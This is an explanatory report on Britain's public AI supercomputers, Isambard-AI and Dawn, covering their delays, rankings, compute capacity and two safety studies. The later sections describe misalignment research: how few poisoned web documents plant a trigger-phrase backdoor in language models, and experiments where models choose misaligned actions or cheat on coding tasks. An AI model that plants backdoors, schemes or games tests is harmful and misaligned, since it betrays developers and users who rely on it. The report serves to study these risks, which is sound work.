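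Some research could start on the first phase. HPCwire's *UK's Isambard-AI Supercomputer Goes Online, Ranking 2nd Greenest Globally* carried a statement that this phase would let organisations like the AI Safety Institute train generative models "at scale", with results as early as May 2024. That was realistic for small models. But by the university's count, almost 60 projects used only about 100,000 GPU-hours between January and early June 2025. The first phase's 168 chips could have supplied over 600,000 in that time, so either the count leaves out some of the work or the chips were often idle.

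The missing 5,280 chips would have supplied about 37 million GPU-hours in a year at 80% use. The delay also used up some of the chips' useful life. The H100 was the best chip available when Bristol ordered it, but by July 2025 Nvidia was selling its successor, Blackwell.

Even so, Bristol built the machine quickly by the standards of public projects. The university says that supercomputers of this size usually take three to five years from funding to use, and Isambard-AI took less than two years from the contract. Salmon reported that London Economics, in its evaluation for the government, called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Its comparison was with other government infrastructure, a much easier standard to meet than the date ministers had announced. A year's delay on a machine meant to last five or six is a moderate loss for science in general, but it was more serious for the government's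 evaluators, whose first task was to test models due out in 2024.

### The world ranking

The first phase entered the TOP500 in 128th place in June 2024 and had fallen to 183rd a year later. The full machine entered in 11th place in June 2025, just before it opened, and was still 11th that November. It was 13th in June 2026 and 15th in November 2026.

Faster machines overtook Isambard-AI, whose measured speed in June 2026 was the same 216.5 petaflops as the year before. In April a minister had told Parliament that it still had the same number of chips, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. The first two to pass it were LineShine, a Chinese government machine about ten times as fast, and HPC7, which belongs to the Italian oil company Eni. Two more had passed it by November, even though that month's list had only 27 new entries, the fewest on record.

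The official speed is slightly low for the whole machine because the test used only 5,040 of its 5,448 chips, judging by the number of processor cores in the entry. At the same speed per chip, all of them would have reached about 234 petaflops. That would not have changed the machine's position in June 2026, when Italy's Leonardo was one place ahead with 241.

Comparing Isambard-AI with machines that use the same chip is more informative, because differences in speed then mostly reflect size. Based on core counts in the June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), Germany's JUPITER used about 23,500 Grace Hopper chips in its test and Switzerland's Alps used about 10,400. ExxonMobil has a machine of the same HPE design as Isambard-AI, with about 3,950 chips. Isambard-AI is a large public computer, but Alps was about twice its size and came a year earlier.

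The university also describes Isambard-AI as the fourth "greenest" supercomputer in the world. That rank comes from TOP500's companion list for energy efficiency and applies only to the 168-chip first phase. The first phase ranked second in 2024, with 68.8 billion calculations per second per watt in a test run tuned to save power. TOP500's figures show that this run was about a quarter slower than the one used for the speed ranking. The full machine has no efficiency rank because its entry lacks a power measurement, but it uses the same chips and cooling and may well be nearly as efficient.

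### What "21 exaflops" means

The ranking puts Isambard-AI at about 0.2 exaflops, while the university and the government usually say 21. The higher figure is for 8-bit rather than 64-bit arithmetic, which accounts for most of the hundredfold difference. A shortcut called sparsity accounts for most of the rest.

McIntosh-Smith and his co-authors give the 8-bit speed as roughly 4 petaflops per chip, or about 21 exaflops for all 5,448 chips. Nvidia rates the H100 at 3.96 petaflops with sparsity and 1.98 without. To use sparsity, a programmer sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero. The chip can then skip half the multiplications, but Nvidia counts the skipped ones as if the chip had done them. Sparsity can speed up a finished model that still works well with half its weights removed, but it is little use in most training, where all the weights need to be free to change.

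Large training runs have also mostly used 16-bit numbers, which halves the speed again. Some developers now do much of the work in 8 bits, but they have to be careful to keep rounding errors from spoiling the result.

The university likes to illustrate the machine's speed by saying that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation a second, would need 80 years to match one second of its work. The answer depends heavily on which speed one uses:

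| Type of calculation | Speed of Isambard-AI (exaflops) | Time for 8 billion people to match one second |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 21 | about 80 years |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 11 | about 40 years |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 5.4 | about 20 years |
| 64-bit, as measured on 5,040 chips | 0.22 | about 10 months |

All these figures are correct, but the third row is the best guide to how quickly the machine can train a model. The first three rows are theoretical maximums, while the last is a measurement.

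### How long a leading model would take to train

The time a training run takes is the number of calculations it needs, divided by the number the machine really does each second. A chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and a well-tuned large run gets about 40% of the rated speed. For Isambard-AI at 16 bits, without sparsity, that gives:

5,448 chips × 0.989 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second

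By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 140 billion tokens, therefore needs about 5.9 × 10^21 operations. The whole of Isambard-AI could do that in 45 minutes. More realistically, a research group with 64 chips could do it in under three days, using about 4,100 GPU-hours. The first phase alone could have done it in a day. Isambard-AI has ample capacity for a safety researcher to train twenty small models on slightly different data.

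OpenAI has never said how much computing it used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10^25 operations. Isambard-AI would need about 107 days for that, or some 14 million GPU-hours. This assumes that the run has the entire machine to itself and no serious faults occur, and it excludes the trial runs that come before the final one. Training in 8 bits might cut the time by up to half. Britain could therefore now train a model on the scale of GPT-4 on a public computer, though with difficulty, which was not feasible with the 984 older chips it had at the start of 2023.

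Leading models have grown a great deal since. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which came out the month Isambard-AI opened. At the same efficiency, that training run would take Isambard-AI more than seven years.

The leading companies do not publish such figures for their 2026 models, but the size of their computers gives some idea. Olson reported in December 2026 that Anthropic can use more than 220,000 Nvidia chips at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, and it has other supplies too. That is forty times as many as Isambard-AI has. If the data centre's chips were only as fast as the ones in Bristol, it could repeat the GPT-4 training run in under three days. Three months of its work would take Isambard-AI about ten years, well beyond the machine's expected life.

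## Dawn in Cambridge: the smaller machine with Intel chips

Dawn has fewer than a fifth as many AI chips as Isambard-AI, and they come from Intel rather than Nvidia. It also went into an existing building, a ten-year-old data centre on the University of Cambridge's western campus. Engineers had it running the TOP500 speed test three weeks after the servers arrived, in time for the November 2023 list, but it did not fully open to researchers until July 2025.

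### Who built it and who paid

The university's Research Computing Services, directed by Paul Calleja, designed Dawn with Intel and Dell. Intel supplied the chips, and Dell supplied the servers. StackHPC, a small British company, worked on the cloud software researchers use to access the machine. According to the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *AI for Research*, UKRI and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which runs the country's fusion programme, also supported the project.

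Dawn has 256 servers, each with two ordinary Intel processors and four Max 1550 AI chips, for a total of 1,024 AI chips. Each AI chip has up to 128 gigabytes of fast memory, a third more than the H100s in Bristol.

Dawn is liquid-cooled, like Isambard-AI. Calleja said in Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn* that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the electricity the data centre's computers use. That is more than twice the figure for Isambard-AI, but the 14% covers the whole building, including older servers without liquid cooling.

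It isn't clear how much public money went into Dawn. Data Center Dynamics reported that Intel and Dell had offered to pay for all of the first phase, while Intel's *UK's Fastest AI Supercomputer* (2023) mentions "additional investment" from UKRI. If the companies paid for most of the hardware, that might explain part of the £50 million gap between the two official figures for the programme's cost.

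Calleja also chose Intel because he thought Nvidia was making it steadily harder for customers to switch to other suppliers. He thought Britain should not depend on one supplier, for the sake of price, delivery times and security. His rule was that a country spending hundreds of millions on hardware should spend two-thirds of it with the market leader and one-third with competitors. The AI Research Resource ended up relying more heavily on the market leader than that, with Nvidia supplying 84% of the chips.

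### Speed and ranking

TOP500's *Dawn* gives a measured 64-bit speed of 19.46 petaflops, about the same as ARCHER2 and one-eleventh of Isambard-AI. The gap with Isambard-AI is wider than the number of chips would suggest, because each Intel chip performed about 19 trillion calculations a second in the test, against 43 trillion for each Isambard-AI chip. Dawn reached just 36% of its theoretical maximum speed in the test.

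The Intel chips' rated performance looks better at the lower precision that AI uses. Intel rates the Max 1550 at a little over 0.8 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, not far below the H100's 0.99. At that rate, all 1,024 chips together would reach about 0.85 exaflops, roughly a sixth of Isambard-AI's figure. Real programs fall short of such ratings on any chip, and Dawn's result in the 64-bit test is a reason for extra caution about Intel's ratings.

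Dawn was probably the UK's fastest AI supercomputer, as Intel and Cambridge claimed, until Isambard-AI overtook it. Data Center Dynamics doubted the claim because ARCHER2 was slightly faster at 64-bit arithmetic and Intel had not published Dawn's low-precision speeds. But ARCHER2 has no AI chips, and Tursa, the older public system with the most A100s, had about a sixth of Dawn's 16-bit speed by Nvidia's ratings.

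Dawn entered the TOP500 in 40th place in November 2023 and fell steadily as other countries and companies added faster machines. It was 82nd in June 2025, 92nd that November and 117th in November 2026. According to Salmon, London Economics used the 2025 ranks when it concluded that the AI Research Resource had given British researchers two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. This description fits Isambard-AI but somewhat overstates Dawn's standing.

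### Moving code from Nvidia to Intel

Most AI researchers write their programs with PyTorch, a free library of ready-made operations. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, PyTorch calls a routine written for whatever chip it is running on. The routines for Nvidia's chips use CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, which Intel's chips can't run. Intel's alternative is oneAPI. A program written purely in PyTorch can therefore run on Dawn, as long as someone has written an Intel routine for every operation it uses.

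When Dawn started up, users needed an add-on from Intel to run PyTorch on its chips. Intel's instructions for training a model list four changes to a program:

- load the add-on;
- pass the model, and the part of the program that adjusts its weights, through an Intel function that speeds them up;
- switch to a 16-bit number format;
- send the model and data to a device called "xpu", where a program for Nvidia chips would normally have "cuda".

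According to the software section of the University of Cambridge's *Dawn* guide, this is straightforward and takes only a few lines of code.

For a simple program, that is probably right. Problems are more likely to come from the software around PyTorch. Many AI projects rely on extra libraries with hand-written CUDA routines that speed up particular steps. On Dawn, a researcher has to find an Intel version, write one, or accept a slower program.

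Software versions are another problem. NHR@ZIB's *PVC AI Tools and Frameworks*, a guide from a Berlin computing centre that has the same type of Intel chip, tells users to install a special build of PyTorch 2.1 and to use Python 3.9 or older. It also suggests going back to an older version of NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, if errors appear. Someone who wants to test an open-weight model in the week it comes out may find that its code needs newer versions of all three. PyTorch 2.5 improved the situation by adding built-in support for Intel's data-centre chips, though only as a prototype. It came out in October 2024, nearly a year after Dawn's first speed test.

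All of this comes from manuals, whose writers have an interest in making the move sound easy. There is little public evidence from Dawn's users about how long they spent on the move. In London Economics' survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits of the AI Research Resource outweighed the time and resources needed to get access, but Salmon reported that result for both machines together. Anyone who gave up on the Intel chips early would also have been less likely to fill it in.

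The two machines also use different types of CPU, x86 in Dawn and Arm in Isambard-AI. Even with the promised connection between them, a team that wanted to use both would have had to prepare its software twice.

Calleja thought the extra work was worthwhile in the long run. He said programmers who write for oneAPI can run the same code on Intel, Nvidia or AMD chips, so they only have to port it once. He pointed out that large scientific programs last about 30 years and hardware about four. This is a good argument for a fusion simulation that a team will maintain for decades, but a weaker one for AI research, where a program may be obsolete within months and PyTorch already hides most of the differences between chips. Safety evaluators in particular may have only a few days with a new model, so a week spent fixing software could leave them no time to test it.

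### Running "in the next 2 months"

On 1 November 2023 the UK government said Dawn was set to be running within two months. Duckett, writing the same week, expected it to be fully operational by the end of the year.

Some researchers got access to Dawn almost on time. The University of Cambridge's *Dawn* user guide dates "Early Access service" to January 2024. The official launch followed in February, when insideHPC's *Dawn Rising* (2024) described the machine as running, with more than 1,000 AI chips. But in April 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament that Dawn was "not yet publicly operational" in July 2024 and had only about 400 chips available, for early users and system testing. He said the AI Research Resource opened in July 2025, with all 1,024 of Dawn's chips.

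These accounts are compatible. The number of processor cores in the TOP500 entry matches the whole machine, so the hardware was working by November 2023. Ministers could say that Dawn was running within two months if "running" meant switched on. But for researchers elsewhere in Britain who were waiting to apply, it was about eighteen months late.

Narayan didn't say why the other 600 or so chips were unavailable in July 2024. Cambridge may have been testing them, or officials may have wanted to open both machines at once through a single application system, since the full Isambard-AI opened in the same month. If those chips stood idle for the whole following year, over 4 million GPU-hours were lost, assuming the chips would otherwise have been in use 80% of the time. That is about four times what it took to train BLOOM.

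Bristol had at most 168 working chips in 2024, so Dawn's 400 were most of the chips the AI Research Resource could have offered the new AI Safety Institute as it prepared to test that year's models.

### What researchers have used it for

The published projects fit the government's original targets of fusion, healthcare and climate modelling. In one of the earliest, UKAEA and the university worked together to build a "digital twin", or detailed simulation, of a planned prototype fusion power plant that is meant to produce net electricity by 2040. The engineers hoped to test parts of the design in simulation before they were built.

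By January 2026 Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to the government's press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026). The press release describes work on environmental change and on personalised cancer vaccines, for which scientists use AI to identify the parts of a tumour that the immune system should attack. Calleja had also told Data Center Dynamics that "the government's own use cases", by which he meant making government departments more efficient, were a big reason for having machines like Dawn.

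Neither these accounts nor Cambridge's own published material about Dawn mentions any AI safety work on the machine, although the Taskforce was promised priority access to both Dawn and Isambard-AI.

The most likely explanation for the lack of publicised safety work on Dawn is that there was little or none. Ministers had given safety as the main reason for the investment, so they had every incentive to publicise an example. Evaluators with a choice would have preferred Nvidia chips, and the much larger machine in Bristol was open by the time all of Dawn was. Some safety work may still have happened without publicity, since government evaluators keep many of their tests confidential and the press release describes only a few of the 350 projects. A university group could also have fine-tuned a small open-weight model on a few of Dawn's chips without the government mentioning it.

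### The expansion of 2026

Dawn was meant to expand from the start, and in 2024 Calleja expected a government-funded second phase, ten times as fast, later that year. Data Center Dynamics reported that the government had promised £500 million for it, but that was the Autumn Statement funding for the whole AI Research Resource. The government cancelled that funding in August, which is presumably why the second phase didn't arrive.

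Two years later, on 26 January 2026, the government announced a smaller expansion of £36 million to increase the Cambridge site's capacity sixfold by the spring, as an early step towards its twentyfold target for 2030. This time the chips were AMD's MI355X. The student newspaper Varsity reported, in *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*, that £16 million would come from DSIT and £20 million from UKRI. The government said the investment included support for a new "National Computational Resource" supercomputer at Cambridge for UK scientists generally, so AI researchers may not get all of the new capacity.

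When Narayan answered Parliament on 27 April, Dawn still had 1,024 Intel chips, and he mentioned no others in Cambridge. The government guidance *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, updated on 4 June, gave the same number. Six days later, AMD (2026) announced that the expansion was in place. The expansion is a separate machine called Zenith, which AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, helped to launch in Cambridge. The government therefore roughly met its spring target, though 10 June counts as spring only by some definitions. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith*, the computing team's own account, describes 18 months of intense work, which would put the start more than a year before ministers announced the money.

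The claim that Zenith is six times as powerful as Dawn is harder to check. National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* attributes the figure to the companies, but neither the companies nor the government said how many chips Zenith has or which precision they were comparing. AMD rates the MI355X at about 2.5 petaflops for 16-bit numbers, three times the Intel chip's speed. At that rate, a sixfold increase would need about 2,000 MI355X chips, or only about 500 if the comparison was between AMD's 4-bit speed and Intel's 16-bit speed.

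Zenith seems to have replaced Dawn in the AI Research Resource. The government's guidance page *AI Research Resource* (2025) still listed Dawn as the Cambridge machine on 25 August 2026, when officials added AMD to the list of partners. By November, the page listed Zenith instead. Dawn was still in that month's TOP500, so Cambridge may be keeping it for other users. If Dawn has left the programme, it spent at most sixteen months there as a fully open machine.

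Users who had adapted their programs to Intel's chips would then have to move again, to AMD's software, ROCm. This move should be easier, since PyTorch's version for AMD accepts the device name "cuda" and runs many programs written for Nvidia unchanged. Handwritten CUDA routines still need converting. Calleja still has an alternative to Nvidia, but it is now AMD instead of Intel. The new Sovereign AI Innovation Lab, which Cambridge announced with AMD and Dell at the launch, will also build on ROCm.

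Speakers at the launch described uses much like Dawn's. Scott Hosking of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, said his team was retraining IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice months ahead, and getting more accurate results. Other researchers are starting to build cancer models on the scale of the National Health Service. The closest thing to AI safety in the University of Cambridge's report of the event is the new lab's aim to help people build and validate "trusted AI tools" for fields such as health and energy.

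The University of Cambridge's *£45 million for the UK’s first AI supercomputer dedicated to fusion power* describes a separate machine, since named Sunrise, that was due to start up in June 2026. The energy department is paying for it, UKAEA will own it and Cambridge will run it. Its £45 million budget is larger than the one for Dawn's expansion.

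## Two experiments on training data run on Isambard-AI

A year after the full Isambard-AI machine opened, the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* described ten of the roughly 1,000 projects that had used it, including two on AI safety. Cambridge has not publicised any AI safety work on Dawn. In the two safety projects on Isambard-AI, researchers trained language models on text they had altered, then looked for changes in the models' behaviour. Their papers are much more detailed than Bristol's short summaries and differ from them in places.

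### How many documents it takes to plant a backdoor

Companies train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could try to poison a model by planting text there in the hope that a company will collect it. The aim might be to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase and then does what the attacker wants. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to contain the phrase.

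In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked how much text an attacker would need to poison a language model. Most of them worked at AISI, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so on that assumption the attack gets harder as models grow. But larger models also need fewer examples to learn something, which might cancel out this effect. The closest earlier experiment couldn't settle the question because it trained models of every size on the same amount of text.

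For the new study, the researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a standard ratio for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They chose gibberish because it is easy to detect right after a model's initial training, whereas a backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests can be detected only after the model has learned to refuse them.

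To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount. They trained each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all. They gave every model 300 test passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and it rises sharply when text turns into gibberish. They counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

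No model learned the backdoor from 100 documents. With 250, the attack worked at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. In the charts in Anthropic's account of the study, 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 in the three larger models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes overlap.

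The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The last column of the table shows how many documents of the same length an attacker would need to reach the 0.1% that earlier researchers had assumed.

| Weights in the model | Tokens of training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
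|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

One person could fairly easily put 250 pages on the web, but 155,000 would take a lot of work. If the pattern continues at larger sizes, attacks get easier as models grow, because developers collect text from more places and the attacker still needs to get only a few hundred documents into the training data.

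The researchers also checked the result with experiments that needed less computing. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights whose developers had published copies from every stage of its training, and resumed training from the halfway point, adding a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models. In one test with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

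Souly and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their results. Their largest model is tiny compared with those of the leading companies, and gibberish is about the simplest behaviour one could plant. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safeguards. The 72 models also never went through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which might remove a backdoor. In a small test on Pythia, further training to answer German questions in English reduced the attack's success almost to zero, but the defenders had the advantage of knowing which behaviour to train against. Other researchers have found that backdoors can survive safety training, especially in larger models. So planting a backdoor seems easy, but it is not yet known whether it would still work by the time the public gets the model.

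### Where the poisoning experiments ran

Bristol presents this as a study done on Isambard-AI, but the 72 models may well have been trained elsewhere. The researchers thank the Isambard-AI team but don't specify which experiments used the machine. They ran the Pythia experiments on Baskerville, the older public system in Birmingham, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's servers. They say Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two others at Anthropic.

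They don't give GPU-hours either, but the model sizes allow an estimate. At six operations per weight per token, the 72 models needed about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. On H100s running at 40% of their rated speed, that is roughly 180,000 GPU-hours, nearly three-quarters of it for the nine largest models. All of Isambard-AI could do the work in a day and a half. However, the paper came out in October 2025, only about three months after the full machine opened. By Bristol's count, all the projects on the first phase used about 100,000 GPU-hours in the first five months of that year.

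The main experiment therefore seems more likely to have run on Anthropic's own computers. Isambard-AI may have handled some of the smaller experiments, such as fine-tuning Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1. This is a guess based on the credits and the dates, which would also fit a short period of training on Isambard-AI in August or September. If the guess is right, the study is stronger evidence for the value of government evaluators working with a company that has plenty of chips than for the value of public supercomputers.

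Wherever the 72 models were trained, the researchers could not have done this part of the work through a company's paid interface. A customer can't add 250 documents to the text the company originally trained its model on, or halve the rest of that text to see whether the proportion matters. The researchers did fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's servers. It needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would obey harmful requests, but they could not find out why because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

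The cost also explains why nobody had done it before. Anthropic said earlier poisoning research tended to be small because training models takes so much computing. Isambard-AI costs £1.30 to £1.60 per GPU-hour over its lifetime, so 180,000 GPU-hours cost about £230,000 to £290,000, a lot for a university group to spend on one experiment. The Pythia runs supported the same conclusion. They were far cheaper, but only because someone else had already trained Pythia from scratch and published the intermediate copies.

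### Whether stories about AI shape a model's behaviour

Training data contains a lot of writing about AI, including news reports, safety research and film plots in which the computer attacks the crew. If a model learns from this writing that AIs tend to lie and seek power, it might behave that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

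Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea in a controlled way. Three of the six authors belonged to Geodesic Research, a small non-profit in Cambridge, and another worked at AISI. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and about 550 billion tokens of training data:

- a baseline, trained on ordinary text;
- a filtered model, for which they used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI (about 9% of the total) and filled the gap with other text;
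- a model trained on ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave badly;
- a model trained on ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs behave well.

The invented documents made up about 1% of the data for the last two models. Other language models wrote nearly 15 million of them as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In many of the good ones, the AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it.

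To measure misalignment, the team used 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The team asked every question in eight formats, half of them with the options swapped, because small models often favour whichever option comes first. The team drew 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the invented documents covered the same scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

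The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. For the last column, the researchers trained all four models further to act as assistants and told them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI documents removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
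| Bad AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence that bad documents do harm is much weaker here. The third model's score of 51% is no worse than the 50% it would get by picking at random, and it did no worse than the baseline on the textbook questions.

Assistant training consisted of about two million example conversations, followed by some 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The gap between the first and last models remained after this training. Oddly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train not to behave that way.

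Adding the bad documents late gave a clearer result. In one version, the researchers added them only during the last tenth of pretraining, a stage called midtraining. In another, they added them in a short extra stage at the very end. These models chose the misaligned action 67% and 74% of the time, well above chance, and still chose it 42% and 43% of the time after assistant training. So bad examples do seem to make a model worse, at least when they come late in training.

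The good documents lowered the models' scores on seven standard tests of general ability by an average of two to four percentage points. Further training on quiz questions and Python code did not undo the documents' effect. Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, are known to start giving extreme answers on unrelated subjects. The documents did not reliably prevent this, and it happened to all four models.

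### Weak points in the comparison

The researchers could train each model only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary by chance. The baseline also came from an earlier project, so it differed from the other models in more than the documents about AI. The late-insertion models are a better comparison because they started from the same partly trained model as the baseline. With good documents added late, they chose the misaligned action only 6% and 1% of the time before assistant training, against 45% for the baseline. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

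A bigger worry is that the models only chose between two written options, which is very different from deceiving someone during a real task. Models of this size can't do real tasks well enough to test for that. The invented documents also closely resembled the article questions. Some ordinary open models did about as well without any special documents. On the same questions and with the same instruction, OLMo 2, which has 7 billion weights, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, and the newer OLMo 3 chose it 13% of the time. More thorough ordinary training may therefore produce the same result.

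The University of Bristol reported that "just 0.1% synthetic" data about good AIs was enough for a strong effect. The main experiment used about 1%. The lower figure matches the late-insertion models, which were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text out of roughly 550 billion, or 0.09%. This text made up 1% of the last tenth of training in one version and half of the short final stage in the other. After assistant training, and with no instruction to be harmless, these versions chose the misaligned action 24% and 15% of the time, respectively, compared with 35% for the baseline and 13% for the model with ten times as many good documents. These results support Bristol's figure when the documents come at the end of training, but nobody tested 0.1% spread evenly throughout.

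The evidence bears less directly on Bristol's headline question, whether science fiction can make an AI misaligned. Tice and colleagues tested two collections of only stories with admirable AI characters, and these helped much less than the mixed documents. The team thought this might be because so much of fiction is plot and scenery, or because the mixed documents were so similar to the test questions. The second explanation would be a problem for the method, since developers can't write documents for every situation a model will encounter.

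### What happened when others tried it

OpenAI also used Geodesic's invented documents in an experiment. Bristol mentions this as a sign of the project's influence but leaves out the result, which was mostly negative. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes the experiment. OpenAI researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training that might have obscured the differences between them.

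On Geodesic's multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, the model trained on text about bad AIs usually behaved as well as the one trained on text about good AIs, and on one test it behaved better. Both did at least as well as the untouched copy. On tasks the models carried out on their own, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three had about the same average scores.

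OpenAI suggested that documents about AI safety of either kind may make the subject more prominent for a model. It also warned that 340 million tokens might have been too few, and it tried only one kind of document at one stage of training. The exchange shows no sign of hostility, and the post's lead author, Tomek Korbak, is an adviser to Geodesic Research. Geodesic now accepts that its method is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a company's full training.

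A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), tested the general technique of adding text about good behaviour before a model's final training, rather than Geodesic's documents specifically. The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a large open-weight model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. In later cases where the two approaches gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%.

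In conversation, the second model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the first. This is a problem for any study that measures alignment mainly by asking questions, as Geodesic's did. The trading world is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies may use the technique differently. But their co-author David Africa had also worked on the Geodesic study as its AISI member, so the team is unlikely to have misunderstood the idea. On present evidence, documents about well-behaved AIs change how a model answers questions like the ones in the documents, but nobody has shown publicly that they reliably change what a capable model does.

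### What had to start from scratch

Geodesic's study is a much clearer example of safety research on a public supercomputer than the poisoning study. The team trained its models on 256 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI and thanked the Bristol centre for access, so the main runs almost certainly took place on that machine. One of the later stages ran on six newer Nvidia chips that Isambard-AI does not have. A complete run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which the team valued at $35,000. Since the baseline already existed, the main comparison needed three new runs, or about 60,000 GPU-hours. The extra experiments added at least one more run.

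Geodesic Research said in a funding appeal that AISI had also given it about $500,000 worth of H100 time for the first quarter of 2026. At the price the team used in its paper, that would pay for around 14 complete runs. Geodesic had three researchers at the time, and told donors that it was short of staff rather than computing.

A company's paid interface would have been no use for the main experiment here either, and a finished product has already had so much safety training that outsiders could not tell what the original training text contributed. Open-weight models solve part of the problem, because anyone can download one that has not yet had assistant training and add documents at the end of its training. For a model of the size Geodesic used, this final stage of one billion tokens would take only about 26 GPU-hours at the speed the team achieved. Adding documents only at this stage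 also had the largest effect of all the versions when measured before assistant training.

Geodesic Research is moving away from full training runs because midtraining "can do the job". Companies had also told it that they would find a change to midtraining easier to adopt. It now works mostly with an open-weight model of about 120 billion parameters, far larger than any model Geodesic could train itself.

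A researcher can train someone else's model on more text, but can't cleanly remove the effects of text it was already trained on. Testing a new filter properly therefore requires training another model from scratch, which takes about 20,000 GPU-hours each time for a model this small.

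## Testing companies' AI models: how far government evaluators need public computers

Ministers also wanted the computers for testing companies' most advanced models. The UK government's founding paper for the institute that became AISI put evaluation first among the institute's three functions. Most of the advanced models are closed and run on their developers' chips, so AISI can do much of this testing without a supercomputer. It needs many more chips when it tests open-weight models or trains models to develop new test methods.

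### How AISI tests a closed model

Suppose AISI wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network. The test goes roughly like this:

1. The developer lets AISI use the model over the internet, often before release, and keeps the weights. In 2026 Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of its model Mythos Preview.
2. AISI's computers create a simulated network with a secret code, or "flag", hidden in it. They also set up a sandbox, an isolated area where the model can run commands.
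3. AISI's software sends the model a description of the task. The model runs on chips belonging to its developer or a cloud company, and sends back text, such as a command to scan the network.
4. AISI's software runs that command in the sandbox and returns the result to the model. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model finds the flag or uses up its budget.
5. A program checks the flag. If the answer is an essay or medical advice, another AI model may do the marking, often through its own developer's paid interface.

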